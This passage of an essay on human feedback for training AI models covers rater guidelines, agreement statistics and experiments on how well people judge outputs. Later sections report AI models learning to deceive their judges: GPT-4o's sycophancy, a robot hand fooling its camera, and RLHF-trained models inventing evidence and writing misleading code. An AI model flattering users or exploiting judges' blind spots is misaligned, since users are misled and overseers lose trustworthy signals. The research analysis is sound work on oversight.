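The instructions, however, didn't settle cases like the emphysema pair. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluation, so the same pair might have received a different label there. The evaluation rules let raters prefer a much more helpful answer even if it was slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in "high stakes" domains such as medical advice.

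In the final evaluation, truthfulness would favour the blunt answer, because the gentle one is vague about a question with a clear reply. But the instructions on harmlessness included treating people with kindness, and the rating screen had a box for answers unsuitable for a customer assistant. A rater torn between the two was supposed to ask which answer was more likely to harm the user, and to record a tie if that was unclear. In borderline cases generally, raters were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A rater who likes straight answers could therefore pick the blunt one and still be following instructions. The label would then reflect the rater's taste where OpenAI's rules left the choice open. Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked, which might have removed the pair from the data.

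Coyne calls the result of such instructions fragmentation. A rater told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply the company's sense of those words, their own or the community's. If raters guess differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of standards. Coyne also faults OpenAI for asking candidates about cultural groups, which he thinks belongs to the evidence account. That criticism seems too strict. If the researchers themselves wanted to catch speech that various groups find offensive, they needed raters who could recognise it, and Coyne's own exception covers that case.

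In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They identified about twenty Mechanical Turk workers who had produced around 80% of the data, and judged them on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge answers well. Unlike OpenAI, they didn't select raters for agreement with the researchers. When they measured it afterwards, raters agreed with them only about 63% of the time, well below OpenAI's cutoff.

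In this system, a rater who finds the blunt emphysema answer more helpful labels it correctly, and so does a rater who prefers the gentle one. Coyne reads this as the evidence account, because Anthropic's researchers hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of fact-checking. It is less clear what the labels were evidence of, but they were weak evidence about medical facts. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts, and found that they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. In each of its three confident mistakes on a separate test, the reward model scored an impressive but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

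The labels are also weak evidence about public opinion, since a small group of American freelancers who write well isn't a representative sample of the public. They most reliably record the taste of people whose conversation Anthropic's researchers rated highly. Still, Anthropic interfered with that taste less than OpenAI did. Coyne argues that Anthropic weakened the raters' independence by discussing hard cases with them in a Slack channel, but Bai and his co-authors describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

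### The rulebooks since ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's launch, users complained that its answers were biased, and OpenAI explained in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) how it instructed its reviewers, the people who rate outputs. Some of the guidance was specific, such as a rule against completing requests for illegal content, and some was broad, such as advice to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI also published part of the guidelines, which covered inappropriate requests and "culture war" topics, according to the summary in *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*.

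In May 2024, OpenAI released the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gave public understanding and discussion as the reason for sharing it. According to the draft itself, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI also intended researchers and data labelers to use it as guidelines when creating RLHF data, and based parts of it on documents it had already used for that purpose.

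Several other companies' rules became public through leaks. Search Engine Land obtained a confidential 170-page Apple document for vendors who rate digital assistant replies. According to *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* (2025), raters scored answers on truthfulness, harmfulness, conciseness and overall satisfaction, among other qualities. The magazine Inc. found safety guidelines from Surge AI that, according to Futurism, had sections on medical advice, hate speech and violence. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, though it was last updated in July 2024.

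Meta's version ran to more than 200 pages and, according to a Reuters report quoted by Willison (2025), defined which chatbot behaviours Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Reuters said the rules let chatbots give false medical information and have "sensual" conversations with children. The extension account is least attractive here, because it implies that if the standards permitted a false answer about emphysema, a rater who marked it down for being false would have given the wrong label.

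Rules of this length are hard to use. Röttger and colleagues point out that raters need training to use long guidelines and enough time to look things up for each item, but some raters in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had five minutes per task. The rules also change. Apple's vendors received version 3.1 in September 2024, and version 3.3 was ready by the end of the following January, according to the dates in Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) and Search Engine Land's report.

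Politico reported in September 2025 that Apple had revised its AI guidelines on vaccines, elections and Donald Trump after Trump's return to office. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* identifies Apple's contractor as Transperfect, a translation company that also supplies data annotation. According to Particle News's summary, a March 2025 version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and told annotators to treat prompts about Apple and its executives as sensitive. Apple and Transperfect denied any change of policy, and Transperfect said it had made more than 70 routine updates in a year.

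Labels collected under different versions of the guidelines could end up in the same dataset. If the rule on warmth was added in version 3.2, earlier labels would favour the blunt emphysema answer and later ones the gentle answer. In the reward model's training data, the rule change would look like disagreement among raters.

Developers don't always write the rules that raters follow. In July 2025 Business Insider found a list of websites that Surge's raters could and couldn't use on a project to improve Anthropic's models. The Mayo Clinic's medical pages were among those allowed. An Anthropic spokesperson said that a vendor had created the document "without our involvement" and that the company had not known it existed, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used*. If so, a rater who checked the emphysema answers against the Mayo Clinic was using a source Surge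 had approved, and the resulting labels reflect Surge's judgment of what Anthropic would want.

### Guessing what the client wants

Raters can sometimes ask about a rule. In 2023 OpenAI said it held weekly meetings where it answered reviewers' questions and learned from their expertise. Challenging a rule is harder, and the best account of how disagreements end comes from people who label images.

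For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli and colleagues (2020) observed work in 2019 at a company in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and at a smaller one in Sofia that employed refugees from the Middle East. They also interviewed managers elsewhere. In Buenos Aires, a question went from the annotator to a reviewer, then a team leader, then a quality analyst, and then a contact at the client, who made the final decision. The founder of the Sofia company said "we usually obey everything that they say" and explained that the client's interpretation usually made sense. When the researchers asked people at these companies to define quality, the answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

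A team in Buenos Aires had to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station. The client gave no categories, so the team had to decide, for example, whether an SUV was a car. The quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value most, even though the team had a chance to use its own judgment. A reviewer called Elisabeth recalled another job in which she was sure she had understood the instructions until the client rejected the work. She concluded that she had been wrong all along.

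The annotators rarely experienced this as pressure. In Sofia, three people sorted faces by age, sex and seven ethnic categories, and the annotator who managed the project was puzzled that anyone would find this difficult. "Everything is clear!" he said. Miceli and colleagues conclude that workers come to see the client's categories as natural and so rarely question them. The researchers also found that nobody recorded who had made which decision, which makes responsibility hard to trace.

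Unlike these workers, many chatbot raters have degrees and firm opinions about prose, and their disagreements with reviewers appear in surveys and interviews. But they have the same reason to guess at the client's wishes, and in the last section's example guessing paid better than careful work. After enough corrections, the rater who liked the blunt emphysema answer might start to see the gentle one as obviously better. The label would then match both the guidelines and the rater's sincere opinion, and a developer who wanted independent evidence about what patients need would have no way to tell that the labels no longer provided it.

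### When users do the rating

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect judgments from people who have not read any guidelines and don't have to satisfy a client. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how using these judgments can go wrong.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update went out on 24 and 25 April, and by the 27th OpenAI could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on the 28th. Its early assessment was that users tend to favour agreeable answers and that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post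 on OpenAI's forum, quotes a simpler explanation the company gave on the 29th, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, said the model felt slightly off. The Spec discourages sycophancy, but none of the automated tests measured it. The test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, estimates that a release has to pass something like hundreds of checks, and says it feels risky to let a person's vague unease outweigh them. OpenAI launched the model and later called that decision wrong. It promised to block future launches over such doubts even when the numbers look good.

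A thumbs-up is evidence that an answer pleased the user. In the emphysema case, the smoker might well give a high rating to a reply that hinted at recovery and a low one to the reply that told him the damage was permanent. He rates the answer before he has either quit or kept smoking, and before his doctor has told him which answer was true. Users know their own intentions, which is a good reason to ask them what they wanted but a much weaker reason to treat their first reaction as a reliable judgment of the advice. Christiano's Hugh instead gives the rating he would reach after considering an action at length.

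By overruling its users, OpenAI treated their ratings as evidence, and it wrote that interpreting feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". If it had regarded users as an authority, it would have had to accept a model that they preferred.

### Who answers for the model

Not every company statement is as clear about this. Coyne worries about a mismatch between how developers describe their raters and how they use them. A developer that relies on independent experts can say that it had good reason to trust their judgment, and one that follows a representative group can say that it had no right to overrule the group. Either defence moves some responsibility away from the developer. But a developer could offer the same defence while choosing raters who agree with it, writing their instructions and discarding labels it dislikes. The raters or "the public" would then seem partly to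 blame for a harmful answer, even though the developer had made nearly all the decisions. Coyne suggests that this might be responsibility laundering, a term adapted from other philosophers' "agency laundering".

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had instructed reviewers, in its guidelines, not to favour any political group, and that biases which emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". This treats the written rule as the company's own and the bias as an accident, although OpenAI had also chosen the reviewers and the method. In the same post, it accepted that technology companies must be accountable for their policies.

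Surveys of the public raise a similar question. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. This is better than not asking, but OpenAI wrote the Spec and decided which disagreements to act on. It would be misleading to say that the public chose the rules, because the respondents informed them without having authority over them. The same applies to jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne lists under authority, in which a model predicts how people from different groups would vote on a case, because the developer still picks the jury.

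There is a good case for central guidelines. If a company writes the rules and has raters apply them, it is plainly responsible for the results. Röttger and colleagues add that outsiders can examine and reject a belief written down as a rule, but not the unstated tastes of individual raters. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* that a published specification also lets people tell whether a chatbot's odd behaviour is intended or a side effect of training. For example, sycophancy was easier to recognise as a fault because OpenAI had already written that it didn't want its models to be sycophantic.

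The case against them is that a few employees decide how a product used by millions should talk about illness or politics. Coyne thinks this risks elitism and paternalism, and OpenAI itself warned in 2023 that making all such decisions alone would break its promise to avoid an "undue concentration of power". These objections are strongest on questions where the public has a stake, and much weaker on whether a chatbot should sound cheerful.

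Most of the benefits of central guidelines also depend on publishing them. Outsiders could criticize Apple's, Surge's and Meta's rules only after someone leaked them. Willison found Meta's decision to keep its document confidential understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems should behave. If a developer published its rule about warmth in medical answers, a lung charity could object that the rule hides the truth from patients, and the developer would have to defend it or change it. If the developer said only that its raters preferred gentle answers, the charity would have no rule to object to.

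## Agreement between raters and what it shows

When raters label items by their own judgment instead of a published rule, the usual evidence that the labels are sound is the agreement rate, which is how often two people give the same item the same label. The rate is easy to measure because nobody has to know the correct answer, but for the same reason it can't show on its own that a label is correct.

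### Correcting for chance

Two raters who never read the answers would still agree about half the time on a choice between two. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for this, compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.23/0.50, or 0.46. On longer scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more than one between neighbouring points.

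The correction can give odd results when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose two raters each flag five of the same 100 answers as harmful, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. Another correction, Gwet's AC1, puts chance agreement at 9.5% and gives a score of 0.89. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) uses AC1 because it is more robust than kappa to lopsided labels. But kappa is the better guide here, because the raters' job was to find harmful answers and they never flagged the same one.

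### Published rates

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the 2019 OpenAI experiment, raters picked the best of four texts, so guessers would have agreed 25% of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, two raters agreed 46% of the time, a rater and one of the researchers 38%, and two researchers 61%. (The main text gives the 46% as agreement between researchers and raters, but a table in the appendix has separate figures for each pairing.)

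The raters therefore agreed with one another more often than with the people whose judgment they were supposed to apply, which suggests that they shared a habit. It may have been a shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues noticed, in which some raters quickly judged a summary's accuracy by checking whether it copied text from the post. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

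A year later, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers trained raters more closely and showed them where they had disagreed. When choosing between two summaries, raters now matched the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 73%. The margins of error overlap, so the raters weren't necessarily more reliable than the researchers. Raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient raters judged the hardest pairs, to about 85%, when the most proficient judged the easiest.

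InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers evidently doesn't guarantee that they will agree more with each other.

Meta measured agreement between raters on evaluations of its finished chat models, not on its training labels. Three people compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a measure suited to such scales. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good.

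Some recent open datasets have much higher figures, partly because of how their makers select labels. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest of up to five scores for each answer. Dropping items on which those three scores still differed widely raised it to 0.791. By then, the researchers and their vendor had excluded about half of all scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) made a similar selection from comparisons by more than 6,400 raters and reached 0.890.

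Keeping only the closest labels raises agreement even if the raters guess. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three must make the same choice, so the three closest labels always match. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-point scale, but the dataset's kappa still covers only the labels it kept. Two of its raters would probably agree less often on a new pair of answers than the kept labels do.

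It is unclear whether such selection improves training. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a public test, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, but the two datasets also differ in their answers and rating methods. In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help, and that it was better to include even the labels from unsure raters.

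Two smaller studies indicate roughly how often careful judges agree. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students agreed on nearly 80% of Chinese-language pairs. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers agreed on 78.0% of 200 comparisons.

The table also includes *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose raters agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Starred figures are the researchers' own. The other corrected figures assume that raters who guess would choose each option equally often. Rates from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, since raters now compare much stronger answers.

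| Source | Who judged | Choice | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Two raters | Best of four summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Rater and researcher | Best of four summaries | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two researchers | Best of four summaries | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two raters | Better of two summaries | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Rater and researcher | Better of two summaries | 77% | 0.54 |
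| | Two researchers | Better of two summaries | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Two training raters | Better answer | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened raters | Better answer | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Rater and researcher | Better of two answers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Two raters | One overall verdict | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| | Two raters | Helpfulness alone | 69.00% | 0.38 |
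| | Two raters | Safety alone | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Three raters | Seven-point comparison | Not given | 0.37 to 0.55* |
| *HelpSteer2*, 2024 | Three closest of up to five | Helpfulness score | Not given | 0.791* |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025 | Three closest of up to five | Six-point comparison | Not given | 0.890* |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Three doctoral students | Better of two answers | Nearly 80% | About 0.6 |
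| *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, 2025 | Two researchers | Better of two answers | 78.0% | 0.527* |

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement of 73% sounds mediocre, but it is compatible with quite accurate raters. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability p, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

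p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p = 0.84, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%.

The same 73% could arise in a less encouraging way. Suppose that everyone gets the easiest 46% of pairs right and raters can only guess on the other 54%. They agree on all the easy pairs and half of the others, which makes 73%. But each rater is right only 73% of the time, and so is a majority of three, because the majority of three guesses is still right only half the time.

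Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they share a mistake. If fluent but false answers fool every rater on one pair in five, and the raters make no other errors, they agree on every pair but are right on only 80% of them. Adding raters who make the same mistake changes neither number.

Stiennon and colleagues published enough figures for a rough check of whether raters' errors were independent. A single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three matched them 77% of the time. If all the errors were independent and every pair equally hard, the majority should have reached about 78%. If the disagreement came entirely from guessing on hard pairs, it should have stayed at 72%. So the raters' errors on this task were apparently mostly independent, and extra votes helped. The check can't detect mistakes the researchers also made, because it treats their choices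 as the standard.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

These calculations assume that each rater has a view that the label records. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't have one. The standard method assumes that a rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the truth when raters differ. Critics have mostly questioned the last assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues think the field should first ask whether the responses are preferences at all.

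In 1964 the survey researcher Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, as if they had no opinion and were just being cooperative. Later research found that people often construct a preference on the spot. For example, they choose differently after reading about a 90% survival rate than after reading about a 10% mortality rate.

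Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses in the same way. A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. A constructed preference depends on what the rater notices at the time, and a measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or careless reading. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rated similar items in two public datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called the person inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms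 (36%).

The PRISM figure overstates the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same chatbot answer, and a person who scores two different answers differently may be rating them correctly. The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including one in which a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater could see as balanced or as evasive. Four were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the user's words and that the same person also scored at 1. The researchers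 classified the remaining case as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The researchers acknowledge that these categories rest on their own judgment of which preferences are plausible. Someone who scores a greeting may also have the rest of the conversation in mind. Since the researchers examined only inconsistent cases, the 44 can't show how common such answers are.

PluriHarms had nobody rate the same request twice, so it checked whether people's scores changed with the wording. One researcher judged three of seven pairs of similar requests to be equivalent, and on those three, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

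Ghafouri and colleagues studied how removing inconsistent raters changes which requests are judged harmful. For each person, they measured how much harm scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. People with below-median ratios, the more consistent raters, rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters that decided by majority whether each request was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

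If that is right, a safety dataset could be systematically too permissive without anyone noticing. But requests within a theme aren't equally harmful. A rater who gives 95 to everything about self-harm gets a low ratio, and distinguishing a worried parent's question from a request for instructions raises it. So the ratio may partly measure how finely a person distinguishes between requests, which would also help explain why "consistent" raters seem stricter.

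The size of the effect is also uncertain. The appendix lists 17 flipped verdicts with only the consistent raters and 11 with only the inconsistent ones, but doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Their sum, 28, is about 18.6% of 150 requests. If the figure was calculated this way, removing the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts. The simulation also lacks a comparison with a random half of the raters, and using only that half would flip some verdicts too.

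Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better noise model, such as one that gives each rater a reliability score like the θ of Liu and colleagues, would not be enough. They reason that a response with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and that errors leaning towards permissiveness don't cancel out. They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They leave open whether removing these responses would improve a reward model.

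Vendors probably can't screen out inconsistent raters when hiring, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. They could instead show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeated items would catch a rater who answers at random, but not one who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative".

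### Noise, ambiguity and values

Raters who are each perfectly consistent can still disagree with one another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates label noise, which includes raters' mistakes, from preference ambiguity, where several answers are valid because users want different things. Disagreement can also come from raters' backgrounds or values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted who disagreed, and reports that its own mental health experts disagreed along the lines of their professional frameworks.

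Changing the task can help identify why raters disagree. When *Safe RLHF* asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose by about five to seven points, so some of the earlier disagreement probably came from raters weighing the two differently. In the summary project, researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons but about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected oversights, or one researcher may have given way to the other. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), raters agreed most on image generation, the only task with an external target, and less on two open-ended tasks.

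A reward model trained on the votes can't distinguish these causes of disagreement. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on each of three pairs of answers. On the first pair, many raters were too rushed to spot an error. On the second, which answers a question about "Mercury", some thought the user meant the planet and others the metal. The third pair is the blunt and gentle emphysema answers, where raters disagree about how to talk to patients. The Bradley–Terry formula fits the same gap in reward to all three pairs.

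With the rushed raters, the model at least learns to favour the better answer, and more labels would make the estimate more reliable. In the Mercury example, it learns to favour the planet, although the best response might be to ask what the user meant. If neither answer did that, more labels on the pair cannot teach the model to ask. In the emphysema example, the model learns the majority's taste, as in Coyne's "majoritarian collapse". *Hidden Consensus* warns that even methods designed to respect diverse preferences can have a similar result if they finally select one acceptable answer as the target.

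Reward models predict raters' choices poorly when the raters see little difference between two answers. Meta's helpfulness model matched 80.7% of labels when raters judged one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they judged the difference negligible or were unsure.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's public comparisons contradicted 26% of the human labels it had learned from. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to judge the pairs, it agreed with the human label on 86% of those the reward model had matched both before and after training on this data, but on only 34% of those the reward model had contradicted both times. They attribute part of the conflict to noisy or ambiguous entries, which fits the low agreement that Anthropic measured. The two AI systems could also share a preference that the raters didn't have.

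### Limits of the measure

Low agreement between raters limits how well any model can predict their labels. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so even a perfect model of that group would match a single new label at most about 84% of the time. If all the disagreement came from pairs on which raters were guessing, the limit would be 72.6%. The actual reward model matched 72.4% of labels from raters in its training data, so it may have been anywhere from almost perfect to about 11 points below the limit.

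A dataset with low agreement between raters can still be useful, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But a developer should put little trust in any single label, and find out why raters differ before paying for more labels.

High agreement shows that raters are applying the same standard. This is useful when the developer wrote the standard and wants raters to follow it, as with the hate-speech guidelines that raised agreement to 94% in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Agreement is weaker evidence when raters are supposed to use their own judgment, since a shared shortcut would also produce it. Comparing raters with researchers can expose a shortcut that only the raters use, as it may have done in 2019. If the researchers make the same mistake, every agreement rate rises, and only questions with independently known answers can reveal the mistake.

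## How accurately people judge model outputs in experiments

Researchers have measured how accurately people judge factual claims, answers to reading questions and computer programs. They count an answer as right if, for example, it passes a set of tests or careful people with no time limit settled on it.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. Five models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone, including one to answer authoritatively and one to be cautious and uncertain. Judges from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, marked each answer for seven kinds of error. They were supposed to check factual claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error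 rates.

Among answers written with no instruction about tone, the judges marked 4.3% as factually wrong, while the researchers marked 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers, and 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive ones. Even if every error the judges marked was real, they caught about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary answers, more than half in cautious ones and about one in eleven in assertive ones.

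The judges had little time to look for errors. They earned 60p per pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically had less than three minutes to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error. They did seem to be paying attention. In an earlier round, the researchers slipped in answers to the wrong question, and judges scored these lower more than 97% of the time.

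The researchers acknowledged that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, since they had designed the experiment, but the gap for assertive answers is too wide for a modest bias to explain. A separate group of judges, who scored overall quality by their own criteria, also gave higher scores to more assertive answers (correlation 0.68). This may be because good answers tend to sound more confident. Either way, a reward model trained on these scores would probably favour a confident tone.

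### How training on approval rewards hidden errors

A developer who trains a system on such judgments rewards it for errors that judges miss. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robotic hand that blocked its judges' view succeeds in 60% of its attempts to grasp a ball, and the judge can always tell whether an attempt worked. The hand can also hover between the camera and the ball, which never works but fools the judge 90% of the time. If the judge's approval is worth one point, a real attempt earns 0.6 points on average and hovering earns 0.9.

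At first the system tries to grasp the ball in 90% of clips and hovers by chance in the other 10%. The judge approves 63% of the clips, though the hand has the ball in only 54%. As training continues, the hand hovers more often, until the judge approves 90% of the clips and the hand never has the ball. This can happen even if the system has no model of the judge, as long as it sometimes hovers by accident.

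Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the problem in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", and the value that the judge places on each:

judge's score = Σ (how far the judge believes a feature is present) × (value of the feature)

real value = Σ (how far the feature is present) × (value of the feature)

When the hand hovers, the judge's average score is 0.9 and the real value is 0. The judge and the developer both want the ball grasped, and the judge is only mistaken about what happened. Lang and Forré therefore propose crediting the judge's approval to the behaviour the judge believed they saw. A developer who knew the judge thought the hand had grasped the ball could infer that grasping is good and reward it.

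The developer would need a model of the judge's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building one with large AI models, but so far they have worked out only the theory. Their method also can't determine how bad it would be for the hand to crush the ball if no clip ever makes the judge believe this has happened, because the scores would then contain no information about it.

A judge who has seen everything can still go wrong by misjudging the system's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference could be disastrous if the car drives imperfectly. The paper also reports a study in which changing human participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities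 changed their preferences.

### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on approval has the same effect on language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the correct answer. In the other task, a model wrote a program that had to pass 34 tests on average.

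For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, now LMArena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot. Those people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

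Thirty-five readers and ten programming judges then assessed the models' work from before and after training. The readers came from Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, although the passages would take about 15 minutes to read in full. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programming judges were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

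| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that judges accepted | Judges' verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

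Judges accepted wrong answers at least 50% more often after the model was trained. In the first reading experiment, their accuracy ended up below chance.

After training, the models gave wrong answers to the same questions, but more convincingly. Wen and colleagues counted accepted errors only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If training had just removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, the models would also have been right much more often, but their accuracy barely changed. When the researchers instead trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models answered more questions correctly and misled judges far less.

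The judges were still putting in as much effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because it was supported by statistics the model had made up.

The trained model's programs were harder to read than the original model's and had fewer separate functions, so judges relied more on running tests. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the judge's first test, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five tests the judge ran. In one example, the judge accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, and rejected the original model's, which passed 58.3%.

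The percentages show that the mechanism works without anyone intending it. These models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot misleads people. The mechanism also works without time pressure in the training data, since the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit. That reward model may have added its own mistakes.

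### Contractors with AI critics

If judges reward errors they can't see, a developer could try to make the errors visible. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. The participants came from the pool of contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review.

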